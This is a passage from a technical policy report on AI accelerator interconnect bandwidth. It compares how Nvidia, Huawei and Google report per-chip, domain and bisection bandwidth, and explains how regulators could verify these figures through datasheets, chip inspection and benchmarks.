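Singla, Godfrey and Kolla (2013), in *High Throughput Data Center Topology Design*, found that bisection can also be too pessimistic. They simulated randomly wired switches in two groups, and gradually moved links from between the groups to inside them. Bisection bandwidth starts to fall as soon as less than half the network's capacity runs between two equal groups. Throughput stayed at its peak for much longer. Their formula for the maximum possible throughput starts to fall only when the share of capacity between the groups drops below

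1 / (2 × average number of hops)

With an average of three hops, the threshold is one sixth. An operator could therefore remove two thirds of the links between the groups, cutting bisection bandwidth by two thirds, before the formula's upper limit on throughput began to fall. Actual throughput could drop sooner, but Singla and colleagues prove that, for a simplified class of networks, it follows the same pattern to within a constant factor.

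The formula also explains why bisection works well for Google's design. In the 16 × 16 × 16 torus, data travels an average of 12 hops, so the threshold is 1/24. The narrowest cut crosses 512 of the 12,288 links, which is exactly that fraction. A large cubic torus has no more bisection bandwidth than all-to-all traffic needs, whereas a randomly wired network can have much more. A single bisection limit would therefore constrain one design more tightly than another.

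### Domains of 8 chips and 72

The largest change since these older studies is that Nvidia's scale-up domains have grown from 8 GPUs to 72. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) mentions plans for domains of 1,152. Wang and colleagues predicted in 2023 that larger domains would help, but with diminishing returns. In their model, going from 8 GPUs to 256 shortened the training steps of a 146-billion-parameter model by 30.6%, while a trillion-parameter model gained little beyond 32 GPUs. Both were dense models, which need large domains less than mixture-of-experts models do.

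The clearest recent evidence comes from a software error found during work on Nvidia's mixture-of-experts model Nemotron 3 Ultra. The software assigned GPUs to expert groups without checking which rack they were in, so some groups spanned several 72-GPU racks and their all-to-all exchanges went over InfiniBand instead of NVLink. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), keeping each group inside one rack raised overall throughput by 20%. The job was a reinforcement-learning run, in which the model also generates text to learn from, so the gain may be somewhat different in ordinary training.

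The 20% is a rough estimate of how much a large domain helps a model like this. But the hardware was the same before and after, so all four bandwidth quantities were too, and a regulator using any of them would have missed the difference.

Ding and colleagues at Cornell University come closest to an independent comparison of several measures. They recorded each calculation and data transfer in real jobs on A100s, then replayed the recordings in a simulator with one property of the network doubled. The original machine had domains of four GPUs, with one-way bandwidth of 300 GB/s within each domain and 25 GB/s on the scale-out network.

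- Doubling the size of the domain shortened training steps by 53.9% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 46.7% for a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.
- Doubling the bandwidth of the scale-out network shortened them by at most 28.7%.
- Two larger jobs, on 128 and 256 GPUs, improved by only 3.9% and 3.4%, because calculation took up most of their time.

The first two results probably exaggerate the effect. The small jobs used only 4.9% of the chips' peak arithmetic rate on average, so they spent far more time on communication than a well-tuned run would. Some of the tests also ran the DeepSeek model on as few as eight GPUs, and doubling a four-GPU domain would put a job of that size entirely on fast links.

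Doubling link speed helped TPU v6e chips up to 23 times as much as it helped A100s on matched training jobs. The TPUs had a third of the A100s' link bandwidth, at 100 GB/s one-way, and almost three times their arithmetic speed. The TPUs were also connected in a torus, which gives data less direct routes between chips. This fits the theory that bandwidth matters most when a chip has little of it relative to its arithmetic speed.

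Simulations also show that the benefits level off. For the 256-GPU job, Ding and colleagues increased domain size, link speed and network speed together. The share of communication that took place during calculation, and so added no time, rose from 53% to 79% with domains of 32 GPUs, but only to 81% with domains of 128. *Scalable Synthesis of distributed LLM workloads through Symbolic Tensor Graphs* (2025) similarly finds that extra bandwidth helps little once there is enough for the model's size.

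The domain size needed depends on the model. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) simulates 8,192 GPUs and compares domains of 64 and 128 GPUs with a "flat" network that is equally fast everywhere. For a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, domains of 128 were less than 1% slower than the flat network. For a model with 29 trillion, domains of 64 and 128 performed about equally, because the heaviest traffic didn't fit inside either. A limit on domain size that has little effect on one generation of models could therefore have a large effect on the next.

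Direct comparisons of 8-GPU and 72-GPU systems are scarce. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, trained mixture-of-experts models on servers with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs each. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports 858 trillion useful operations per second per GPU for a model with 1.2 trillion parameters on up to 512 GPUs. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 1,233 trillion for the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 on 72-GPU racks with the same generation of chip.

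The racks are 44% faster on those figures, but only part of the gap can be due to the domain. To save memory, Tao and colleagues had the chips repeat some calculations, which lowered throughput by about a fifth in their tests. Without that, their system might have reached about 1,070 trillion, which would narrow the gap to 15%. The two systems also used different models and software. A 15% to 20% gain from larger domains would be consistent with the Nemotron result, but there is little evidence for such a gain.

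### DeepSeek-V3 on two generations of hardware

DeepSeek-V3 is useful for comparing the measures because engineers have trained it on very different systems. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports 1,048 trillion operations per second per GPU on Nvidia's GB200 racks, compared with the 432 trillion that DeepSeek reached on H800s. The table uses Nvidia's published peak for the GB200, about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second per GPU.

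| Quantity | H800 servers | GB200 racks | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training speed per GPU, operations per second | 432 trillion | 1,048 trillion | 2.4 times |
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic per GPU, operations per second | 989 trillion | 2,500 trillion | 2.5 times |
| NVLink bandwidth per GPU, one-way | 200 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 4.5 times |
| NVLink-to-compute ratio, one-way | 202 bytes per million operations | 360 | 1.8 times |
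| GPUs per domain | 8 | 72 | 9 times |
| Aggregate domain bandwidth, one-way | 1.6 TB/s | 64.8 TB/s | 40 times |

Training speed rose almost in proportion to peak arithmetic speed. Both systems achieved 42% to 44% of their 16-bit peak, even though the newer one had far more bandwidth by every measure. Aggregate domain bandwidth was the worst predictor of training speed, since it rose by a factor of 40 while training speed rose by a factor of 2.4. Each domain's bisection bandwidth is half its aggregate bandwidth, so it rose by the same factor and was no better as a predictor.

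The extra bandwidth may still have reduced the engineering effort needed. DeepSeek had to design its model and software around the slow links, and according to Nvidia's report, all-to-all exchanges can take up to 60% of training time in models of this kind if nobody optimises them. For a regulator, though, the comparison suggests that a skilled developer can make up for a moderate shortage of bandwidth.

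That may become harder with the next generation of hardware. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026), which describes software for running expert layers on 72-GPU racks, notes that Nvidia's Vera Rubin has 3.5 times the 8-bit arithmetic speed of the GB300 but only 1.67 times the bandwidth within the domain. Its ratio of bandwidth to compute is therefore less than half the GB300's, so communication is likely to limit training more often. The same percentage cut in bandwidth could then slow training more than it did on the H800.

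### Ranking the four quantities

This ranking is based on how closely each quantity tracks training speed in the evidence so far, not on how easy a limit would be to measure or enforce.

1. **Per-chip bandwidth (medium confidence).** Reducing it slowed real jobs on unchanged chips, and DeepSeek had to redesign its training to cope with less of it. Its main weakness is that a byte per second on the network card can matter much more than one on NVLink, so separate limits would probably track speed better than a single total.

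2. **Bandwidth-to-compute ratio (medium to low confidence).** Experiments that slow the links on one type of chip support this measure just as well as per-chip bandwidth. It comes second because it helps to predict how efficiently a chip will train, but not how fast. If communication limits most runs on Rubin, the ratio could become the better guide.

3. **Aggregate domain bandwidth (low confidence).** Large domains do seem to help mixture-of-experts models, perhaps by 15% to 20%. The aggregate exaggerates that benefit enormously, and the number of chips in the domain may be a more useful figure on its own.

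4. **Bisection bandwidth (medium confidence for dense models, low for mixture-of-experts models).** Llama 3 trained well with about a seventh of full bisection, and a cluster without a spine can score zero or the maximum. The measure is much better at predicting all-to-all exchanges on a torus, so it could move up the ranking if a study showed that large mixture-of-experts runs on TPUs slow down in proportion to it.

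## Do vendors report the same thing?

Per-chip bandwidth tracks training speed better than the other three quantities, but a regulator can apply one limit to every vendor's chips only if the published figures mean the same thing, and at the moment they don't. Nvidia's headline figures include both directions, while Google's technical literature gives figures for one direction. Huawei did not specify in its launch announcement whether its figure covered one direction or both.

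The table converts the published figures to a common basis of one-way bandwidth per chip package. It compares only three vendors and omits Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's Helios.

| System | Published figure | Direction | What it counts | Chips per domain | One-way, per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 1,800 GB/s per GPU, 130 TB/s per rack | Two-way | NVLink only | 72 | 900 GB/s |
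| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72, June 2026 | 3.6 TB/s per GPU, 260 TB/s per rack | Two-way | NVLink only | 72 | 1,800 GB/s |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72, November 2026 | 3 TB/s per GPU, 216 TB/s per rack | Not given, but almost certainly two-way | NVLink only | 72 | 1,500 GB/s |
| Huawei Atlas 950, launch keynote | 2 TB/s per chip, 16.3 PB/s in total | Not given | Links between AI chips | 8,192 | 1,000 GB/s if two-way |
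| Huawei Atlas 950, product page | Cabinet total, equal to 1.68 TB/s per chip | Two-way | Links between AI chips | 64 per cabinet | 840 GB/s |
| Google TPU v5p | About 540 GB/s per chip | One-way | Links to neighbouring chips | Up to 8,960 | 540 GB/s |

Rubin has 2.8 times the bandwidth of the TPU v5p when both are measured on the same basis, but comparing Rubin's reported 3 TB/s with the v5p's 540 GB/s gives 5.6 times. The v5p is also several generations behind Google's TPU 8t, so either ratio is a poor guide to how the two companies' current products differ.

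### Nvidia's two sets of figures

Rubin appears in the table twice because Nvidia changed its specification. Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet lists 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth per GPU and 260 TB/s per rack, and its NVLink page still listed those figures in late August. By November, its product page for the rack listed 3 TB/s per GPU and 216 TB/s per rack.

In October, Nvidia lowered the NVLink bandwidth it specifies for a pair of Rubins from 7.2 to 6 TB/s. HardverFokusz.hu's *Módosultak az NVIDIA Vera Rubin specifikációi* (2026), a Hungarian news report from 26 October, found the change by comparing new Nvidia documents with the June plans. Nvidia seems not to have announced it at first. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) describes it as a quiet edit to the specification sheet.

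A few days later, an Nvidia representative told the hardware site Wccftech that the older figures were preliminary targets and that the new ones reflect what the system sustains in volume production, according to TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026). This is plausible, since the June datasheet included a warning that its values were preliminary. The representative added that outside benchmarks of Vera Rubin had used the production specification all along. If so, only calculations based on the datasheet need correcting, not published test results.

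The explanation leaves out how the chip lost a sixth of its bandwidth. Rubin has 36 links, which at 100 GB/s two-way each would total 3.6 TB/s. A 3 TB/s chip could have 30 working links, or all 36 running at five sixths of their planned speed. A regulator would want to know which is true and whether the change is permanent. A Rubin with six dormant links that software could turn back on might still count as a 3.6 TB/s chip under the 2022 US export rule's clause on programmable chips.

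Nvidia also cut the bandwidth of Rubin's memory at the same time, from 22 to 19.2 TB/s, and the cause of that cut is clearer. SemiAnalysis had reported that memory suppliers were struggling to reach the speed Nvidia wanted, and it expected early shipments to deliver closer to 20 TB/s. Slow memory doesn't directly explain slower NVLink, though, because the two use separate circuits.

The new NVLink figure of 3 TB/s is almost certainly two-way, as the old figure of 3.6 TB/s was. It could be read as one-way because the current specification table has a footnote marking networking bandwidth as bidirectional but none for NVLink. But 3 TB/s one-way would be 6 TB/s two-way, and Nvidia's explanation makes sense only if the new figure is a reduction. The old figure must have been two-way because Nvidia claimed it was over 14 times the bandwidth of PCIe Gen6, which is true only for PCIe's two-way figure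 of 256 GB/s.

The revision also makes generations harder to compare. In August, Nvidia advertised Rubin as having twice Blackwell's NVLink bandwidth, but the production figure is 1.67 times Blackwell's. Even that ratio may mix two kinds of measurement, since Blackwell's 1,800 GB/s is a nominal rate, whereas Nvidia describes the new Rubin figure as one the system can sustain.

Arithmetic speed may have changed too, depending on the product. TecStudio reports that peak 8-bit training speed fell from 140 to 130 × 10^15 operations per second. ServerNews' Russian report, *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026), gives Rubin's arithmetic speed as unchanged. Both can be right, because 140 was the June figure for the HGX Rubin NVL8, a server with eight GPUs. Each GPU in that server would now peak at 16.25 × 10^15 operations per second,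 compared with 17.5 × 10^15 for each GPU in the rack.

Chips with the same name and NVLink bandwidth can have different bandwidth-to-compute ratios. For 8-bit operations and one-way bandwidth, the ratio is about 92 bytes per million operations in the server and 86 in the rack. In June it would have been 103 in both. A regulator who used the ratio would have to specify the product and date it applies to.

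### The extra network bandwidth

While NVLink bandwidth fell, Nvidia's figure for networking bandwidth rose from 0.4 to 0.45 TB/s two-way per GPU, and from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s for the rack. The network joins racks into a cluster, so a 12.5% increase in its bandwidth would matter for training if it were real.

The 12.5% increase more likely comes from Nvidia starting to count an additional card than from faster network ports. Ports usually come in speeds such as 400 or 800 gigabits per second (50 or 100 GB/s one-way), and a 12.5% increase would need an odd speed like 900. The additional card would be a data-processing unit, which handles jobs such as storage traffic and security so that the main processor doesn't have to. Each server in these systems can have one. Nvidia's current version, BlueField-4, runs at 800 gigabits per second, or 0.2 TB/s two-way.

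| System | GPUs | Networking in June, two-way | Networking after October, two-way | Increase | 800-gigabit cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 28.8 TB/s | 32.4 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 18 |
| HGX Rubin NVL8 | 8 | 1.6 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 0.2 TB/s | 1 |
| Vera Rubin NVL4 | 4 | 0.8 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s | 0.2 TB/s | 1 |

In all three systems, the increase corresponds to a whole number of cards. Faster ports would have raised all three by the same percentage, but the four-GPU NVL4 gained 25% and the others 12.5%. The count for the rack also matches its hardware, since a standard block of eight Vera Rubin racks contains 144 BlueField units, or 18 per rack. Nvidia hasn't confirmed any of this, but the figures are hard to explain another way.

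The 0.45 TB/s per GPU therefore appears to include a quarter of the bandwidth of a card that four GPUs share and that mostly does other work. Without that quarter, each GPU has 0.2 TB/s one-way to the rest of the cluster instead of 0.225. An 8-bit training run would then need about 88,000 tokens per rack to keep Rubins busy, up from the earlier estimate of about 78,000.

Nvidia's June datasheet gives the NVL4's networking bandwidth one-way, as 0.4 TB/s, while the other entries in the same row are two-way. The same datasheet lists the NVL4's network speed as 800 gigabits per second per GPU, which for four GPUs comes to 0.4 TB/s one-way, or 0.8 TB/s two-way. A reader who compared the entries directly would conclude that a GPU in the rack has four times the networking bandwidth of a GPU in an NVL4, when it has only twice as much. TecStudio's statement that networking rose 12.5% in every configuration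 doesn't hold for the NVL4, whether its two-way bandwidth is taken as 0.4 or 0.8 TB/s.

### Totals for a whole system

Most large totals are one chip's bandwidth multiplied by the number of chips, not measurements of a whole machine. Huawei's 16.3 PB/s for the Atlas 950 is an example. Multiplying 8,192 chips by the 2 TB/s in Huawei's keynote gives 16.4 PB/s, while using the 1.68 TB/s on its product page gives 13.8 PB/s. Huawei's two per-chip figures, and therefore the two totals, differ by 16%, nearly the same gap as Nvidia's.

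Like any aggregate, Huawei's total of 16.3 PB/s would be the same however the chips were wired together. If the figure is two-way and the network is non-blocking, one half of the chips could send about 4.1 PB/s to the other half. If the links at the narrowest point were instead oversubscribed seven to one, as they are between blocks in Meta's Llama 3 cluster, that rate would be about 0.6 PB/s.

The total also depends on how many chips the vendor assumes. AMAX's *fifth generation nvidia nvlink*, a page from an Nvidia reseller, gives a total of 1 PB/s for NVLink on Blackwell, while Nvidia's page gives 130 TB/s for the same generation. Both start from 1,800 GB/s two-way per GPU, but AMAX multiplies by the 576 GPUs that the technology could in principle connect, and Nvidia multiplies by the 72 in a rack. For the Atlas 950, the total for the full 8,192-chip system is 128 times the total for a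 64-chip cabinet.

Nvidia's June datasheet contains some smaller examples:

- The figure 28.8 TB/s appears in it with two meanings. One is the NVLink bandwidth of an eight-GPU server and the other is the networking bandwidth of a 72-GPU rack.
- The rack's 65 TB/s between GPUs and host processors is the sum over 36 processors at 1.8 TB/s each. The NVL4 has two of those processors, yet its entry is 1.8 TB/s and not 3.6, so that column apparently gives the rate for one processor.
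- The rack's 260 TB/s is a rounded figure (72 × 3.6 is 259.2), which is harmless unless a legal limit happens to fall in between.

A more misleading claim on Nvidia's NVLink page is that the switch connects "every GPU pair" at 3.6 TB/s. This is true of any single pair, as long as neither GPU is also sending data to any other GPU. But a rack of 72 GPUs has 2,556 pairs, and if all of them could exchange data at that speed at once, the total bandwidth would be 9.2 PB/s, about 35 times the real total.

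### What counts as one GPU

The choice between counting packages and counting dies matters because Nvidia has changed its definition of a GPU twice. A Blackwell package contains two large dies, and Nvidia counted the package as one GPU, so a rack of 72 packages was an NVL72. In March 2025 Nvidia announced that it would count dies from Rubin onward, so the Rubin rack, which also has 72 packages, became the NVL144. In January 2026 the company went back to counting packages and renamed the same rack the NVL72.

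The name NVL144 has since acquired another meaning. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) uses it for a future rack, code-named Kyber, with 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs. An NVL144 in a 2025 contract or licence could therefore have half as many packages as an NVL144 in a contract or licence from late 2026.

If each die counted as a chip, Rubin's two-way bandwidth would be 1.5 TB/s, less than the 1.8 TB/s that Nvidia lists for a package of Blackwell, the chip Rubin replaces. A company trying to stay under a per-chip limit would have a reason to prefer this way of counting, so a rule can't leave the definition of a chip to the vendor.

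Nvidia's current specifications count by package, but the column for a single GPU omits the link to the host processor. That link appears only in the columns for the rack and for a pair of GPUs, so no single column gives the full per-chip bandwidth.

### Who publishes bisection bandwidth

Neither Nvidia's current specification table nor its June datasheet lists bisection bandwidth. This hardly matters for a single rack with a non-blocking fabric, because its one-way bisection bandwidth is half the one-way total. When the specification changed in October, that figure fell with the total, from about 65 to 54 TB/s. The bisection bandwidth of a cluster of many racks can't be calculated from a rack's specification, because it depends on the switches and cables the buyer chooses.

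Google's engineers have been more open in their technical papers, describing the wiring of the TPU v4 in enough detail for an outsider to calculate its bisection. Meta disclosed the size of the blocks in its Llama 3 cluster and the oversubscription between them. Both disclosures came in research papers about systems already in use, so they are useful for checking a method but too late for an official deciding on a sale.

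Even companies that describe bisection often do so in relative terms. Meta's blocks of 3,072 GPUs have "full" bisection bandwidth, meaning the switches can carry everything the network cards can send. At the usual 50 GB/s one-way per GPU, that is about 77 TB/s for the block, or 25 GB/s per GPU. A Vera Rubin rack also has full bisection bandwidth, but relative to NVLink rather than to network cards, so it has 750 GB/s per GPU, 30 times as much as Meta's blocks.

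A bisection figure is also almost meaningless without a direction and a list of the links it includes, because the figure for a cluster without a spine can be either zero or the maximum, depending on which links are counted.

### Which figures a regulator could compare now

Per-chip bandwidth over the scale-up links is the easiest quantity to compare today. All three vendors publish it or a figure that converts to it. A regulator usually also needs to know only whether the figure counts one direction or both, and whether it is for a package or a die. Mistaking either can change the result by a factor of two, a large error for a legal limit, but the regulator can settle both points by asking the vendor.

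Aggregate domain bandwidth has these problems too, and it also depends on the size of the domain, which changes the result eightfold for Nvidia and 128-fold for Huawei. The bandwidth-to-compute ratio depends on the number format, which can change the result almost ninefold for Rubin. Vendors publish the arithmetic speeds needed to calculate the ratio, and Nvidia's footnotes separate sparse from dense figures, so fixing the format would make the ratio nearly as comparable as per-chip bandwidth. Bisection bandwidth is the furthest from being usable.

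A few reporting rules would fix most of this:

1. Give every bandwidth as a one-way rate in bytes per second.
2. Report it per package, and state how many compute dies the package contains.
3. List the links to other AI chips, the links to the host processor and the network cards on separate lines. Data-processing units need a line of their own.
4. Report both the rate of the product as sold and the highest rate that the hardware could reach if someone re-enabled disabled links. Date each figure and keep the old ones public.
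5. State the number of chips behind every total, and the largest number that the installed switches could join.
6. Give the peak arithmetic rate for each number format, without sparsity, for the same product as the bandwidth.
7. For bisection, give the smallest one-way capacity between two equal halves and say which links it includes. The seller can do this for a rack, but only the operator can do it for a cluster.

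None of these rules would require a company to reveal its software or chip designs, but operators may object to publishing the last figure and prefer to give it to a regulator in confidence.

Vendors already publish most of the figures needed, as Nvidia's Rubin shows. With the corrections above, Nvidia's public figures give 1.5 TB/s one-way over NVLink, 0.2 TB/s over the network cards, two compute dies per package, 72 packages per rack and a bisection bandwidth of 54 TB/s one-way within the rack. Nvidia would still need to clarify two entries. The link to the host processor is either 0.45 or 0.9 TB/s one-way per GPU, depending on which of Nvidia's descriptions is right. The highest NVLink rate the hardware could reach is either the 1.5 TB/s that Nvidia now sells or the 1.8 TB/s it originally planned.

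## Which quantities can an outsider measure?

Nvidia could clarify both entries in reply to a letter, but a regulator may also have to check machines whose makers or owners it doesn't trust. To do so, the regulator can examine paper records or a chip bought on the open market, inspect the building, or test the machine while it is running.

| Method | What it gives | Likely error | What the owner must reveal |
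|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets and customs declarations | Nominal per-chip bandwidth and the number of chips shipped | A factor of two if the direction or the definition of a chip is unclear, otherwise up to about 20% | Nothing |
| Laboratory work on a purchased chip | The most that any chip of that model can carry | Too high if some lanes are spare or disabled | Nothing |
| Counts during an inspection | Aggregate bandwidth and a ceiling on bisection | Very small for chips, but a factor of two or more for optical modules | The size and layout of the machine |
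| Benchmarks on the live machine | The rate that the machine achieves with its current software | Too low, by 13% to 72% in published tests of one Huawei system | Machine time and some control over the software |

Counting a machine's lanes or cables gives an upper bound on its bandwidth, because data can't travel over a link that doesn't exist. If that bound is below the cap, the machine complies whatever software it runs. A benchmark gives only a lower bound, because the machine may be able to go faster than it did in the test. A benchmark result below the cap is therefore much weaker evidence of compliance, since the owner may have slowed the machine for the test.

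### Paper records and purchased chips

Datasheets are free to consult but have the inconsistencies described earlier. A customs declaration typically gives a product's description, quantity, value and destination. An official can multiply the quantity by the datasheet bandwidth, but this gives a total for a shipment, not for a machine. This method also misses chips that never cross a border, such as Huawei chips made and used in China.

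A laboratory can check the bandwidth figure on the datasheet. Technicians open the package, photograph the silicon and count the SerDes circuits that drive the links. They then multiply the count by the fastest rate at which a lane works reliably.

Huawei's Ascend 910C, the chip in its CloudMatrix 384 system, is an example. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a package with two dies, each with seven transceivers for the scale-up network. BestHub's *Inside Huawei's CloudMatrix384* puts the chip's bandwidth at just over 392 GB/s one-way, or about 28 GB/s for each of the 14 transceivers. A laboratory that found 14 transceivers and measured 28 GB/s on one of them could confirm the total without Huawei's help. Each die also has an interface to the scale-out network, which a full count would have to include.

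One sample is enough to establish a ceiling because a manufacturer prints every chip of a design from the same set of masks. Some chips may have faulty or disabled lanes, but none can have more lanes than the design. The main risk is that the manufacturer sells different silicon under the same name, so inspectors would want to compare the sample with a few chips chosen at random from the site. A company that doesn't sell its chips would have to give inspectors a sample.

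Timing a transfer between two working chips is easier than counting lanes, but the result is less general because it depends on the board as well as the chip. *Dissecting the Graphcore IPU Architecture via Microbenchmarking* (2019) reports separate one-way and two-way tests of an AI chip from the British company Graphcore, so it is clear whether each figure counts one direction or both. Two chips on the same board exchanged data at 55 GB/s one-way and 108 GB/s two-way, while chips on different boards reached only 28 GB/s one-way and 55 GB/s two-way.

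### Adding a measured arithmetic rate

Measuring the bandwidth-to-compute ratio requires one more test, in which the chip multiplies large matrices in a stated number format. Zuo and colleagues ran this test on the Ascend 910C at 8 bits and reached 77% to 83% of its peak rate, depending on matrix size. Their efficiency figures imply a peak of about 1,500 trillion operations per second for the package, so the nominal ratio is about 260 bytes of one-way bandwidth per million operations.

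A regulator could safely divide an upper bound on bandwidth by a measured arithmetic rate. The chip's true arithmetic rate is at least as high as the measured one, so the result is an upper bound on the ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic, about 315 to 340 bytes per million operations for this chip. The owner also has a reason to cooperate with the measurement, because a faster arithmetic result lowers the ratio. The regulator would still have to fix the number format, for the reasons given earlier.

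### Counting inside the building

An outsider can calculate aggregate domain bandwidth from just the per-chip figure, the number of chips and an agreed boundary for the domain. CloudMatrix 384 has 48 servers with eight chips each, so its aggregate is 384 × 392 GB/s, or about 151 TB/s one-way. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could begin counting chips in data centres immediately, since this needs no new technology. They also propose installing cameras to make sure declared chips aren't moved.

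The edge of the domain is harder to see. Nvidia's current domain fills one rack, while Huawei's fills 16, including four with only switches. Inspectors can follow the fast links to the last switch or look for the edge with a benchmark. *HCCL* (2026), which describes communication software for Meta's own AI chips, reports tests on groups of up to 128 chips in racks of 16. Inside a rack, all the data used the fast links. In an all-to-all exchange among 32 chips, half the data left the rack, and the measured rate moved towards that of the slower network between racks. An inspector who repeated a test with 8, 16, 32 and 64 chips would see the rate change between 16 and 32.

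An outsider can check the owner's description by counting switches. According to Zuo and colleagues, each CloudMatrix server has seven switch chips, and each chip has 16 links to a second layer of switches. The 48 servers therefore have 48 × 7 × 16 = 5,376 links to that layer. The second layer has 112 switch chips with 48 ports each, which also makes 5,376. If every link carries 28 GB/s one-way, half the servers can send about 75 TB/s to the other half. This is half the aggregate, as expected in a non-blocking network.

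Optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light at each end of a fibre cable, are easier to count than switch ports, but the count is much more likely to mislead. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that the system has 6,912 modules labelled 800G. At 100 GB/s each, that would be 691 TB/s, more than four times the actual one-way aggregate. Each cable has a module at both ends, but halving the total to account for this still gives 346 TB/s, more than twice the actual figure.

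The count makes sense if each module carries two of the 28 GB/s links and "800G" is roughly the sum of both directions. The scale-up network would then use 5,376 modules. The other 1,536 are exactly four per chip and could belong to the network that joins one CloudMatrix system to another. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but it shows that inspectors need to know what each module connects to before they multiply the number of modules by the bandwidth of each.

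### What a benchmark reports

Vendors and operators already test communication speed when they install or repair a cluster, so a regulator wouldn't have to invent a benchmark. NVIDIA's *Measuring Performance* describes two open-source tools. nvbandwidth measures transfers between pairs of GPUs and between GPUs and host processors, and nccl-tests runs collective operations such as all-reduce on many GPUs together.

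The nccl-tests suite prints two speeds for each run. "Algorithm bandwidth" is the amount of data divided by the time taken. "Bus bandwidth" multiplies this by a factor that reflects how much data each chip has to send. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses the same factors for its Trainium chips. For *r* chips, they are:

- 2(*r* − 1)/*r* for all-reduce
- (*r* − 1)/*r* for all-to-all
- 1 for a simple transfer from one chip to another

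Suppose eight H100s each hold 10 GB of gradients and finish an all-reduce in 0.05 seconds. The algorithm bandwidth is 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 GB/s. The factor for eight chips is 2 × 7/8 = 1.75, so the bus bandwidth is 350 GB/s. Bus bandwidth is the number to compare with the H100's nominal one-way speed of 450 GB/s, so the links ran at 78% of that speed. If 72 chips had links running equally fast, their bus bandwidth would still be 350 GB/s, but their algorithm bandwidth would be 177 GB/s. AMD's *RCCL Benchmarking* recommends bus bandwidth for judging how well large collective operations use the hardware.

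A reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?* points out that only the algorithm bandwidth is measured. The bus bandwidth is calculated from it, on the assumption that the chips do all the adding. When switches add up the gradients instead, each chip sends its data only once. Eight H100s using their full 450 GB/s one-way would then have a calculated bus bandwidth of 788 GB/s, more than the links can carry. According to Nvidia, adding in the switches is on by default wherever the hardware supports it. An inspector should turn it off or use a test that involves no adding.

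NVIDIA's *Run NCCL Benchmarks* describes a tool that compares measured bus bandwidth with an expected value for each type of system, which helps customers find machines that are too slow. A regulator would instead need to find machines that are faster than their owners claim, and those owners have an incentive to produce slow results. A result far below the expected value could still be a useful sign that the owner has disabled something.

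### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 as a test case

Published measurements of CloudMatrix 384's bandwidth vary by more than a factor of three. *StrataCL* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the bandwidth of the system's scale-up network as "nearly 400 GB/s", but reports measurements of 170 GB/s one-way between chips in the same server and 150 GB/s between servers.

Those rates are 43% and 38% of the specified 392 GB/s, but that figure covers a package with two dies, and Hu and colleagues appear to have tested one die at a time. A single die has a nominal 196 GB/s, so the tested links probably reached 87% and 77% of what they should carry. Interpreting a benchmark, like interpreting a datasheet, therefore depends on whether a "chip" is a package or a die.

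The table also includes tests of "dispatch", the all-to-all exchange that sends tokens to experts. All the percentages assume 196 GB/s one-way per die.

| Measurement | One-way bandwidth per die | Share of nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer within a server | 170 GB/s | 87% |
| Direct transfer between servers | 150 GB/s | 77% |
| Dispatch of large batches, 32 dies, Hu and colleagues' new software | 130 GB/s | 66% |
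| The same, with Huawei's standard software | 98 GB/s | 50% |
| Dispatch of small batches, 8 dies, Zuo and colleagues | 71 GB/s | 36% |
| The same, with 256 dies | 54 GB/s | 28% |

Some of the gap comes from packet overhead, which no software can avoid. The rest has several causes:

- Small messages spend much of their time waiting. Hu and colleagues found that with blocks of 64 kilobytes, coordination between chips took about 77% of the time in a ring. Sending directly to every chip at once was up to 4.5 times as fast.
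- Processor cores have to issue the transfers. Reaching 95% of peak bandwidth took 24 of the 48 cores that handle communication on each die, so a test that used fewer cores would give a lower result.
- Standard software copies data into a separate buffer before sending it. Removing those copies raised bus bandwidth by more than 30% in one collective operation on blocks above 8 megabytes.
- Large groups are harder to coordinate. Zuo and colleagues attribute the decline between 8 and 256 dies to their software.

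Separate tests don't always agree either. For small-batch dispatch on 32 dies with Huawei's standard software, Zuo and colleagues measured 62 GB/s and Hu and colleagues measured 61 GB/s. For the return trip of the experts' results, they measured 105 and 68 GB/s respectively. Zuo and colleagues also report that bandwidth is less than 3% lower between servers than within them, while the direct transfers in Hu and colleagues' tests slowed by 12%. Both teams included Huawei engineers, so an outside inspector would probably have more trouble getting consistent results.

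Measured bandwidth depends on the software on Nvidia hardware too. *HetCCL* (2026) compares its own communication software with Nvidia's on the same four A800 servers. The HetCCL software reached 97% of the Nvidia software's bandwidth when chips shared data, but 59% when they also had to add it up. A legal test would therefore have to specify the software version, the operation, the message size and the number of chips.

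### Why bisection bandwidth is harder to establish

To calculate bisection bandwidth for an unfamiliar network, an inspector needs to know what every cable connects. The owner's management software can produce a map, but the inspector has to trust that software or trace every cable by hand. Tracing a random sample would help the inspector check the map. If 300 sampled cables all match it, the inspector can be about 95% confident that the map is wrong about fewer than 1% of the cables.

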